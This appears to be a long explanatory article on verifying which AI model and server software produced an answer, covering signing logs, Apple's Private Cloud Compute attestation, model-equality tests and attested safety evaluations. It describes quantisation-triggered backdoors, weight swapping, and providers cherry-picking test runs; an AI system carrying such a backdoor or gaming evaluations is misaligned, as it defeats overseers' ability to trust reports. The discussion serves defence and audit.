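The records link together like the pharmacy company's three entries. The format also covers updates that remove the influence of someone's data after a deletion request. In tests with LLaMA models and a set of film ratings, logging added 3.4 milliseconds to each training step, slowing training by 5.7 percent. Accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percent, and checking the chain took under a second.

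The logging adds little overhead partly because *AuditableLLM* assumes that the company performs its updates correctly. The prototype also keeps the log on storage that the company manages, so it has the same weakness as a chain that never leaves the company's server. A dishonest company could also train the model without logging the update. An auditor who sees only hashes and metadata can confirm that the records are consistent with each other, but not that the metadata describes the update accurately. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to a ledger that also covers deployment and monitoring. The paper does not test whether such records change anyone's behaviour and leaves that to future field experiments.

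Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a longer chain. It starts with a signed record of the training data, continues with records of the weights, any quantisation and the deployment on a server, and ends with a signature on each answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. In principle, a patient with a signed dose recommendation could trace it back to c6b8, a41f and the training data.

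For quantisation, the record lists the hashes of the source files, the new files and the conversion tool, along with the largest error and the mean squared error introduced in each layer. Anyone with both sets of files can recompute the errors, and Sharif suggests rejecting models whose errors are too large. One threat he considers is a model that behaves well at full precision but maliciously after quantisation, an attack with a reported success rate of 88.7 percent. Error limits may be weak protection against this attack, because an attacker who chooses the original weights so that ordinary rounding triggers the malicious behaviour will produce errors of ordinary size.

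Sharif's text is an individual draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts expire after six months unless someone replaces or updates them. This one is dated 31 March 2026 and is set to expire on 2 October 2026. It is labeled "Standards Track", which means only that Sharif intends it to become a standard.

SCITT, the supply-chain architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, shows the remaining steps. It replaced a draft under Birkholz's own name, went through more than 20 revisions in an IETF working group, and became RFC 9943. The IETF's *Review request* (2025) page lists it as a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues still described SCITT as early-stage and unsuitable for production. Developers now have a settled text to build on, but its publication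 doesn't show that model publishers use it.

### Old versions with valid signatures

In January, the pharmacy company released version 2.1 to fix a security fault. Suppose an attacker takes over the download server and sends pharmacies version 2 instead, together with its original signature file. The hashes match the manifest, the signature is genuine and the entry is in Rekor, so the pharmacies install the version with the fault. This is called a rollback attack, and signing alone does not prevent it, because an old signature remains valid.

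The established defence is The Update Framework, a specification for software update systems. The publisher signs a list of the current files and their hashes, along with a version number and an expiry date. The user's software stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower one. However, a new user has no stored number to compare, and an attacker can withhold new lists from any user. Expiry dates limit both risks. A small signed file that expires quickly, often after a day, identifies the latest list, so an attacker can replay an old state only until that file expires.

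The publisher revokes a version by issuing a new list without it. If a key is stolen, the holders of separate root keys, normally stored offline, replace it by signing a new list of trusted keys. Sigstore distributes its own trusted keys this way, but signing a model with the library does not add the model to a list of current versions, so the publisher or hub has to maintain one. That list only shows which version is current. The patient asking about version 1 also needs the log, which keeps the entry for a41f after the company removes that version from the list.

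Sigstore's short-lived certificates mostly remove the need to revoke signing keys. The timestamp shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the signature years later. But if a thief takes over the publisher's login, the thief's signatures will pass the same checks and stay in Rekor, so the publisher has to tell users which ones to reject.

Sharif's draft instead has the company change the keys that sign answers at least once a month. Each old public key stays online for a recommended 30 days, and then the company moves it to its own archive. If someone steals a key, the company takes it offline at once and publishes a signed notice, and users must reject everything signed with it, apparently including answers from before the theft. A patient with a year-old signed answer would need the company to supply the key, even though the company might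 prefer that she could not prove her case.

### How many publishers sign their models

No count of signed models in 2026 appears to be public. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that fewer than 2 percent of models on Hugging Face used an older signing option, in which publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves. Python's main package index dropped a similar option in 2023, after few developers had used it and users could not verify many of the signatures. Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires signatures.

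In a paper that NVIDIA staff helped to write, CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Anyone who downloads a model from the catalogue can check for the signature. NVIDIA controls both the models and the catalogue, so its example is weak evidence of how signing would work on hubs where thousands of independent publishers would each have to sign. Meiklejohn and colleagues were working with Kaggle to build signing into its hub, and they suggest making it the default for uploads.

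All of these figures are for models that users can download, not for models that stay on a company's server.

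## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and devices that refuse unlisted software

People who use an AI model through an online service never receive its files, so they cannot hash them and compare the result with a signed manifest. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Before a device sends such a request, it checks what software the servers are running. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that a Mac proofreads a text itself but sends it to PCC to be summarized. The device decides this without telling the user, and no setting keeps all requests local.

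*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's June 2024 announcement of the service, makes three guarantees about a user's data. The servers use the data only to fulfil the request. They delete it after returning the response and keep none of it in any form. Nobody at Apple can see it, not even staff with administrative access. End-to-end encryption could not provide these guarantees, because the model has to read the request. They therefore depend on the servers' software, and every upgrade could break them. Apple gives the example of a cloud service whose new version logs more than the old one and accidentally captures sensitive data, with no way for a researcher to notice. The day after the announcement, Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, asked, "How do you ensure that privacy isn't broken by a future code change?"

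Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, which administrators of other services use to log in and run commands. Logs and metrics can leave a server only in formats that Apple has specified in advance. At every restart, the server replaces the encryption keys of its data volume, which makes anything stored there unreadable. But a new software build could undo any of these choices, so Apple also needs a way to show which build is running.

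### One upgrade, step by step

Suppose Apple fixes a bug in build 1 of the server software and prepares build 2, with the measurement 8f3e (again a made-up hash).

1. Apple signs a list of all the code that may run on the server. The server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads this list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running.
2. Apple enters 8f3e in an append-only log.
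3. Apple publishes build 2's software image, the complete set of compiled programs including the operating system. It promises to do this within 90 days of the log entry, or when relevant software updates become available if that is sooner.
4. The servers restart with build 2. Each has a certificate from Apple for keys held in its Secure Enclave, and each can now attest to the measurement 8f3e.
5. A user asks her iPhone to summarise a long document. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, offers the phone a small group of servers without knowing who she is. The phone checks their certificates and attestations and looks for their measurements in the log.
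6. The phone encrypts the request and then encrypts the key to it separately for each server that passed. The load balancer and the other machines along the way cannot read the request.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write this kind of check as a formula:

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

B is the server's software, m(B) is its measurement, and L is the log. The device accepts the server only if the attestation is valid and m(B) is in L.

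Suppose someone at Apple starts a few servers with a build that saves every request. If the build's measurement is not in the log, phones will not give those servers a key, so the servers cannot read any requests. If Apple does add the measurement, researchers will see the entry and expect a matching image. With a log that is only available for reading, an operator can run unlogged software and users will still send it their data. The hash chain in *AuditableLLM* has this weakness. PCC is closer to Certificate Transparency, where browsers reject certificates that lack timestamps from logs.

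A phone can confirm that 8f3e is in the log, but not that Apple has published the software image behind it. Build 2 could therefore handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders can examine it, and any fault they find will already have affected users. If Apple missed the deadline, researchers could see that a logged measurement had no image, but phones would still accept the servers. Apple's 2024 post also sets no period for keeping old images available, so anyone who wants to examine build 1 after several years may need to have saved a copy.

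### How outsiders inspect a release

Apple first gave auditors and selected researchers access to its inspection tools, then opened them to everyone on 24 October 2024, the date of MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). The main tool is the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use it to list the releases in the log, check that the log is consistent, download the programs for each release, start a release, and modify or debug it. Apple adapted the boot process and the kernel for the virtual machine, but the programs that run on them are the same as on a real server.

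A researcher could download build 2 and the earlier build, compare the programs that handle requests, and test whether build 2 lets more data out. Apple publishes some of the relevant source code under a limited-use licence. One published program filters the logs that leave a server, and another runs on the user's device and enforces the check against the transparency log. Apple also leaves two pieces of low-level startup software unencrypted in the images.

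Most of the source code is not public, so researchers have to work from compiled programs. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple has removed the symbols, the names that would help a reader understand these programs. The builds are also not reproducible, meaning that an outsider cannot compile the source code and get the same program byte for byte. A researcher can confirm that an image matches 8f3e, but not that Apple built it from the published source code.

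Apple pays for reports of flaws. The largest reward, $1 million, is for an attack that lets someone remotely run any code with any permissions. A way to access a user's request data outside the protected servers can earn up to $250,000. A way to run unattested code, which would break the link between the log and what the servers are running, can earn up to $100,000.

### Flaws in the request tokens

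Dittmar and colleagues say they were the first to reverse-engineer the PCC software on users' devices. They presented their work in the summer of 2026, more than a year and a half after Apple opened its tools to the public. They confirmed that the device uses the PCC protocol but also found that the servers handled some requests differently from Apple's description.

The differences concern the tokens that show a device may use the service. A device first obtains a long-lived token and uses it to get a batch of one-time tokens, one per request. Apple issues both kinds with blind signatures, so it signs each token without seeing it and cannot later link it to the person who received it. Dittmar and colleagues altered the tokens stored on a Mac and sent requests to Apple's real servers.

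| What Apple's name, documentation or code implies | What happened |
|---|---|
| A one-time token works once | The same token worked between two and five times |
| The server checks that the one-time token came from the long-lived token | Requests succeeded after the researchers swapped in either or both tokens from another Mac |
| The server checks the long-lived token's signature | Requests succeeded with the signature overwritten by zeros |

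None of these flaws exposes the text of a request, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. A finding more relevant to privacy is that each one-time token comes with an extra random value, and anyone who has this value and both tokens can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request.

The signature result is the most relevant to upgrades. Apple's published source code contains the check, but Dittmar and colleagues concluded that it did not seem to be active, and they did not establish why. The cause may be a setting that Apple can change without a new build. Apple's security guide includes a chapter on properties that Apple can configure while servers are running, according to a copy of the guide's contents list held by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents.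 Whatever the cause, a researcher who relied on the source code would have been wrong about the service.

The public record of these flaws is the conference paper and the test framework the researchers released with it. The measurements in the log identify the builds running at the time, but not their flaws.

### What a measurement leaves open

The phone checks which program will receive the data, but not what the program does with it. Husain and Nguyen built a small simulation to show what can go wrong. Their example is Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses PCC to turn raw sensor data from an iPhone camera into an authenticated photograph.

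The researchers wrote two server programs and entered both in a simulated log. The first processed a photograph and returned it. The second did the same but also kept a gradient, the set of adjustments that a model would make to its weights if it trained on that photograph. Both programs passed the client's checks and returned identical files for each of the 27 test photographs. The second program also kept about 48 KB of data per photograph, and the researchers could use this data to reconstruct a 64 × 64 pixel version almost exactly.

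The reconstruction needs only simple algebra. Suppose the first layer of a model computes z = Wx + b, where x is the list of pixel values. The gradient for row i of W is δᵢx, and the gradient for bᵢ is δᵢ, where δᵢ measures how much output i contributes to the error. If δᵢ is not zero, dividing the first gradient by the second gives x. A server that deletes the photograph but keeps the gradient can therefore still reconstruct the photograph.

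Husain and Nguyen's experiment shows that a phone cannot detect this kind of dishonest behaviour from the log or the returned photograph. They did not test Apple's servers or claim that Apple trains on users' photographs, and they authorised the dishonest program themselves. On the real service, Apple would have to sign such a program, log it and eventually publish its image, and the program would have to get the gradient off the server before a restart erased it. Researchers might detect the behaviour if any of them studied that image. Auditors and bounty hunters may have examined releases without publishing anything, but there is little published work for a service that has run since 2024.

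The log reveals even less about how the model behaves. Apple protects the model files against tampering the same way it protects the code, so nobody should be able to swap the model on a running server. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes an attack by the security firm's own researchers that does this on other systems, replacing a model's weights as the software loads them. The research environment runs demonstration models, so outsiders cannot use it to test whether an upgrade made the production model less accurate or more likely to give a harmful answer. Dittmar and colleagues had to send test questions to the live service. They concluded that it used the same model from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January.

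### Trust in the hardware and in the phone

Researchers have shown that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat some of the hardware protections that attestation relies on. Software flaws can also weaken these protections. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* record two vulnerabilities that AMD disclosed in February 2024 in SEV-SNP, its technology for shielding a virtual machine from the computer it runs on. They could let a privileged attacker read stale data or interfere with the virtual machine's integrity. Google applied fixes and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

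Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might get into one of its servers. It photographs the components at high resolution during manufacturing and checks the servers again when they arrive at the data centre, with an outside observer present. To limit what a successful attacker would gain, Apple sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address, and makes each request readable by only a few servers. An attacker who controlled one server could therefore read only a small share of requests and could not choose whose. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over how it prepares servers for the service.

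Users also have to trust the iPhone software that checks the log, which Apple writes and can change in the next update. An update that accepted any server signed by Apple would let servers run unlisted software, and the log wouldn't show this change because it lists only server software. Dittmar and colleagues examined the device software in macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2. Their results are evidence for those versions, and someone has to repeat at least part of the work for later ones.

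### The move to Google's data centres

In January 2026, Apple and Google agreed to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models (Shrivastava, *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech*, 2026). On 8 June, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Until then, it had run only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. The new servers use Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip.

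Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the core requirements "remain exactly the same". Apple still approves all the software, and its devices trust no other software. Apple has added an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who subverted one vendor's hardware could not forge it with that alone. Husain and Nguyen observe that users also have to trust more companies and products under this arrangement.

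Apple made the same guarantees for the new hardware from the first day, but most of the earlier evidence for them did not apply to it. Tests of the Secure Enclave and Apple's boot process reveal little about an Intel processor in a Google data center. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview period, so some requests had fewer protections than before while the preview lasted. It also said it would update its security guide later in the year, and it promised public research tools and access to live servers in a research mode.

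New features can also change what a promise covers. The 2024 post says the servers keep no user data after they return a response. The contents list copied by ConductAtlas includes a "Multi-Turn Agent", which holds conversations over a lasting connection "with bounded cross-request state", so some information from one request remains available for the next. This may be compatible with the original guarantee if Apple treats the whole conversation as one request, but a reader in 2024 would probably have assumed a narrower meaning of "request".

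### Who else holds the log

Apple's 2024 post names no outside party that holds or countersigns the log. Unless outside witnesses sign the log, Apple could in principle show different versions of it to different users (a split view). In October 2024, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* asked Apple to add witness signatures. The commenter, kfreds, works on Sigsum, a transparency log designed to spread trust among several parties.

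Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) explains that the company publishes the hash of each server program in a ledger before the program handles any traffic. The document does not mention an outside holder or witness for the ledger either. Enforcement also works differently from Apple's. Google's internal systems check each server against Google's own reference values and give it a secret key if it passes, and phones communicate only with servers that can show they have the key. The document does not describe phones checking the ledger for a server's hash, so, as described, users have to trust Google to withhold keys from unlisted software.

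Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases, to reduce the risk of an "undiscoverable modification of the system". For the first release, it relied partly on a review by the security company NCC Group (2025), which listed limits to its coverage of several components, including the transparency log.

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. The phone compares the server's measurements with a ledger that a third party maintains. To get a phone to accept a secretly altered build, Meta would have to get the ledger holder's cooperation or change the WhatsApp app.

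## Finding out which version of a language model answered

Apple's devices check a server's software before sending it a request, but most customers of commercial language models have no comparable check. They send a request naming a model to the provider's API (the interface through which programs use the model) and get text back. If the pharmacy company had rented a model this way instead of training its own, its March statement about 500 refusals would describe a model whose files it had never seen. The company could identify the version it was describing only as precisely as the provider's name for the model allowed.

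### What a model's name fixes

A snapshot is a model as it stood at one release. An alias is a name that the provider can move from one snapshot to another. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) contains examples of both. In January 2026, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini, which refers to a voice model, to a snapshot dated 15 December 2025. Customers who wanted the previous model had to request the snapshot gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. The alias chat-latest follows the model that ChatGPT uses, and OpenAI repointed it in August, October and November 2026.

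According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to the same model throughout its lifetime. Older IDs contained a date, but those since the Claude 4.6 generation do not. The guarantee doesn't cover the aliases that Anthropic's API accepts for some earlier models. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed aliases such as claude-3-7-sonnet-latest, which the company typically switched to a new version within a week of its release. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* reports that "stable" versions of Google's Gemini models ordinarily stay fixed, while "latest" names switch to newer versions.

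A customer therefore can't tell from a model's name whether it always refers to the same version. Neither gpt-5.6 nor claude-opus-5-5 contains a date, but gpt-5.6 is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, while claude-opus-5-5 is a pinned version.

Parts of the service can change while the model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models encoded images. It kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In March, it had fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 and told customers they did not need to do anything. In February, it changed the software that runs GPT-5.2, making the model about 40 percent faster, and said the weights were unchanged.

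Providers also run checks alongside the model. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors some requests for signs of misaligned behaviour and can stop a conversation for review, so a refusal may come from such a check rather than from the model. The system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's text, is separate from both the model and these checks. OpenAI writes the one for ChatGPT, and API customers write their own.

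| Part of the service | How far an API customer can fix it |
|---|---|
| Dated snapshot or Claude model ID | Until the provider retires it |
| Alias such as chat-latest | Not at all, though the customer can choose another name |
| The customer's own system prompt | Completely, if the customer keeps old copies |
| Image encoding and serving software | Not by name, since OpenAI changed both under fixed names |
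| The provider's safety monitoring | Not by name, since it runs separately from the model |

Pinning a snapshot only postpones the change. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that two research models and their dated snapshots would shut down in July. In August, it gave six months' notice for four speech transcription models. It also announced in June that it would close its Evals platform, where customers could build and run tests, so a company that kept its dose tests there has to move them.

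After a model version is shut down, the customer has to switch to a successor, and the provider may describe the switch as compatible. OpenAI classes changes in model behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible, according to an unofficial 2025 copy of its API documentation. The pharmacy's program would keep working after such a switch, but its dose tests might give different results.

### How GPT-4's answers changed in 2023

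In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, and the share of its code that ran unedited fell from 52 to 10 percent. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

The first prime test used only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tried composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite". Always answering "prime" scores 100 percent on a list of primes and always answering "composite" scores 0, but either strategy scores 50 percent on an even mix. The first test therefore detected a change in behaviour but could not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, because it had not established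 that the March version could tell primes from composites.

The result for code had a similar weakness. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* notes that the code did better once the researchers corrected the formatting. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the prime test, and accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 percent. They attributed part of this drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

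The distinction between what a model can do and what it does matters less for a guarantee about refusals, because a model's ability to refuse doesn't protect a patient who gets a dose recommendation anyway. To find out why an update broke the guarantee, the company would need access to both versions and tests that distinguish a lost ability from a change in behavior. Chen and colleagues had access to both versions because OpenAI was still serving the March snapshot in June.

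### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

Chen and colleagues knew which snapshots they were comparing. A customer who suspects a silent change does not. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. The customer picks a set of prompts and collects N answers from a reference and N from the API. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. If P(y | x) is the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the API, the null hypothesis is

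H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every answer y.

Counting identical answers would not get far. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 of them. With 25 prompts and answers 50 tokens long, there are more than 10^256 possible pairs of prompt and answer, so even two samples from the same model may have no answer in common. Gao and colleagues therefore measure partial similarity. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, k(y, y′) is the number of positions at which they have the same token. For answers to different prompts it is zero. The test statistic, an estimate of the "maximum mean discrepancy" (MMD), is

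MMD = (average k within the reference sample) + (average k within the API sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples).

Suppose the reference answers one prompt with "Take one daily" and "Take one nightly", and the API answers it with "Ask your pharmacist" and "Ask a pharmacist". Counting each word as a token, the answers within each pair match at two positions and answers from different pairs match at none, so the statistic is 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. If both samples came from the same model, answers would match about as often between the samples as within them, so the statistic would be close to zero.

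To judge whether a value is large, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute the statistic each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the customer rejects H₀.

Gao and colleagues tried this on open models they had altered themselves, using 25 snippets of Wikipedia text as prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt. The test detected quantisation or an added watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written) in a median of 77.4 percent of trials, but it was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were not. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected swaps between models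 from different families, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers serving four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5 percent threshold, one or two of the 31 would fail by chance even if all of them served the published weights, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The result doesn't reveal a provider's motive, because a mistake in the sampling settings can produce the same result as deliberate quantising to save money.

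A customer of a closed model has no published weights to compare against. The pharmacy company could save 250 answers in March and compare them with 250 new ones each month. This would test whether the model had changed since March, but it would not identify the model the provider was serving in March. At the 5 percent threshold, 12 monthly tests would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent.

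The test can also miss an important change. A model that recommended a dose in 0.6 percent of cases would do so only once or twice in 250 answers, too rarely to distinguish from chance. The test can flag unimportant changes too. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant under the same name to make its answers easier to read and less heavy with bullet points, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A monthly comparison would probably flag that update even if refusals had not changed.

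Later tests extract more information from each answer but need more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes a "rank-based uniformity test" that Zhu and colleagues published the same year. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the API and typically 100 from a copy of the reference model, then works out how highly the reference ranks the tokens that the API chose. If both are the same model, these ranks should be spread evenly over their range. The auditor has to run the reference model and read its token probabilities, so customers of closed models can't use the test. *DiFR* contrasts both tests with checks that use the same random seed as the provider. A language model picks each token partly at random, but an auditor with the seed and the weights can work out almost exactly which tokens an honest provider would have produced. These checks require the provider's cooperation.

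OpenAI has recently reduced what customers can see and set. GPT-6 Astra does not return token probabilities or let customers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Gao and colleagues' test works without probabilities but assumes that the two sets of outputs it compares were sampled with the same settings. If OpenAI changed the default temperature, the test could report a different model even if the weights had not changed.

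### Which Model Spec applied to which model

Statistical tests show whether behaviour changed, but not what the provider meant the model to do. Developers publish system cards with major releases, reporting how they tested a model and what risks they found. A card names the model, but outsiders can't confirm that the model now answering requests is the one the developer tested. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave.

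The Model Spec's own history is well documented. The first version appeared in 2024. According to an unofficial copy of its GitHub page, OpenAI keeps an archive of every released version since the second, dated 12 February 2025. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post for every update, so readers have to check the archive for changes. A revision of 18 August 2026 clarified the rules on relational interactions with teenagers and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

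OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October 2026. The revision organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's list of changes, the revision also removes most of the detailed style guidance and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

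The revision also changed the rule that a model should control and communicate side effects from a "root" rule to a "user-level" principle, as the blogger thezvi found by comparing the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers cannot override root rules but can override user-level principles with an explicit instruction. The effect may be small, because users could already authorise many side effects, but a reader who relied on the August text would wrongly think that users and developers cannot override this rule.

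Matching a version of the Model Spec to a model is harder. Suppose a user got an answer on 1 November from GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on 29 September. The Model Spec on OpenAI's website on 1 November was three days old, a month newer than the model. The August version was current when the model came out, but OpenAI may have trained the model before finishing that version. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI explains that it usually writes the document for behaviour up to three months ahead and that training may lag behind it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged, when it published the October version, that its models did not yet fully reflect it. From the dates alone, the user can't tell whether the answer broke a rule the model was trained to follow or came from a model trained before the rule was written. OpenAI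 could settle this by naming, for each model snapshot, the version of the Model Spec it used in training and testing.

OpenAI has a test suite that could supply part of this record. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the suite, which measures how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI found that successive models complied more closely, but cautions that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. A reader checking whether an old model followed the rules of its time would need its score against the version of the Model Spec in force then.

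In the Model Spec, OpenAI also makes promises about its own conduct, such as never using system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in ChatGPT and its other products. This is one of the "red-line principles", which thezvi found unchanged in October. The archive is the right record for this promise because the promise binds the company from the day of publication, whichever model is running.

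### When the model is no longer available

Suppose the patient in the pharmacy case writes to the company in Portuguese and asks whether version 1 would have refused her. If the company rented version 1 from a provider that has since shut it down, and nobody tested it in Portuguese, nobody outside the provider can find out, because they can no longer send the model new requests. The saved results of the 500 English requests are still evidence. With an open model, anyone who kept the files could run the Portuguese test today.

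In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models that it uses significantly inside the company from then on. Preserving the weights makes later tests possible, but it doesn't give customers access to retired models. To repeat an old test, Anthropic would have to load the weights into compatible serving software with the same sampling settings, and the customer would have to supply the old system prompt and test requests. The repeated test might not reproduce a refusal that came from a separate filter.

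An outsider would also need a reason to believe that the restored model was the original. If Anthropic published a hash of each model's weights before retiring the model, an auditor with access to the restored files could hash them years later and check that the two hashes matched. A statistical comparison of the restored model's answers with saved ones would be weaker evidence, but it would not require access to the files.

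### Evaluations tied to an exact system

A provider could also create better evidence at the time of the test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a record designed for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants want to know that the agency used the model and rules it declared, but the agency doesn't want to publish them because applicants could then tailor their applications to the model.

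The design uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. It works as follows:

1. The agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and puts the list in a public log.
2. When an application arrives, the agency's software hashes the original file, removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version.
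3. The processor measures the model, rubric and software it has loaded and signs the measurement, as in other forms of remote attestation.
4. The model scores the application inside the protected area, which hashes the full input and the output.
5. The protected area signs everything together before the result leaves it.

The signed record is

B = E ‖ Sign(E), where E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}.

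The four values of H are the hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the model's full input and its output. M is the measurement, A is the processor's signed report, τ is a timestamp from an outside authority, and O is the output itself. An auditor can check that M matches the public list, that the agency evaluated the file the applicant sent, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

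Bicakci adapted the idea from "attestable audits", a 2025 design that runs AI safety tests in the same kind of protected area. The pharmacy's provider could run the dose tests this way, using the 500 requests in place of an application. The March statement would then include an exact measurement, and a reader could still verify the record after the provider retired the model.

The record would confirm which model refused the requests, but not whether those requests were a good test. Bicakci emphasises this limit and adds that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own list of approved hashes. A provider could also run the tests ten times and publish only the best record, which would pass every check. To prevent this, the provider would have to log each run before knowing its result. Customers would also need a check like the one Apple's devices make, to confirm that the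 servers answering them have the same measurement as the system in the test.

An August 2026 proposal for frontier models would let outsiders repeat a developer's safety tests. The developer would include a hash of each deployed snapshot in the model's ID, run the tests for its system card inside a trusted execution environment, and keep complete, tamper-proof transcripts. It would also deposit a copy of the exact system with a third party and commit in advance to a release schedule. For example, the copy could be released once openly available models are at least as capable in every dangerous area the developer tracks. After the release, anyone could check the copy against the hash, rerun the tests, and ask new questions.

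If the hash covered the image encoder as well as the weights, OpenAI's September fix would have given GPT-6 Sol a new ID. But replaying a test exactly requires deterministic inference, where the same input and settings always give the same output. Inference with large models is often not deterministic, because processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the rounding differences can change a token. A replay on ordinary servers could therefore differ from the transcript even if the developer had been honest.

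Under the proposal, zero-knowledge proofs could show before the release date that the hashed model produced a given answer. Bicakci considers that these proofs require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. Until they require less, outsiders would have to rely on the attested transcripts, and a patient who asks a year after the test might still be waiting for the model's release.

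## Proving the seL4 kernel's guarantees again after each change

A proof about a program can cover every input, whereas the transcript of a safety test covers only the requests in it. The developers of seL4 have kept such a proof up to date through 17 years of changes. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory, processor time and access to hardware, so a fault in it can expose every program on the machine. It is small, with 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code according to Heiser (2026). The team finished the first proof on 29 July 2009 and released the code and proofs to the public in 2014.

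### The theorem and its assumptions

The developers wrote a specification, a description in formal logic of how the kernel responds to each call from a program. The main theorem, functional correctness, is that the kernel's C code C does only what the specification S allows:

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S)

The seL4 proof rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checks that each step follows from the rules of logic.

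Other theorems extend this one to the compiled program and to security properties. For some processors, a proof shows that the compiled program does what the C code does, so users need not trust the compiler. The security proofs start from the specification and show that one program cannot change another's data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with its access to resources (availability) or learn its information (confidentiality). These guarantees depend on correct setup, since two programs with write access to each other's memory are not isolated.

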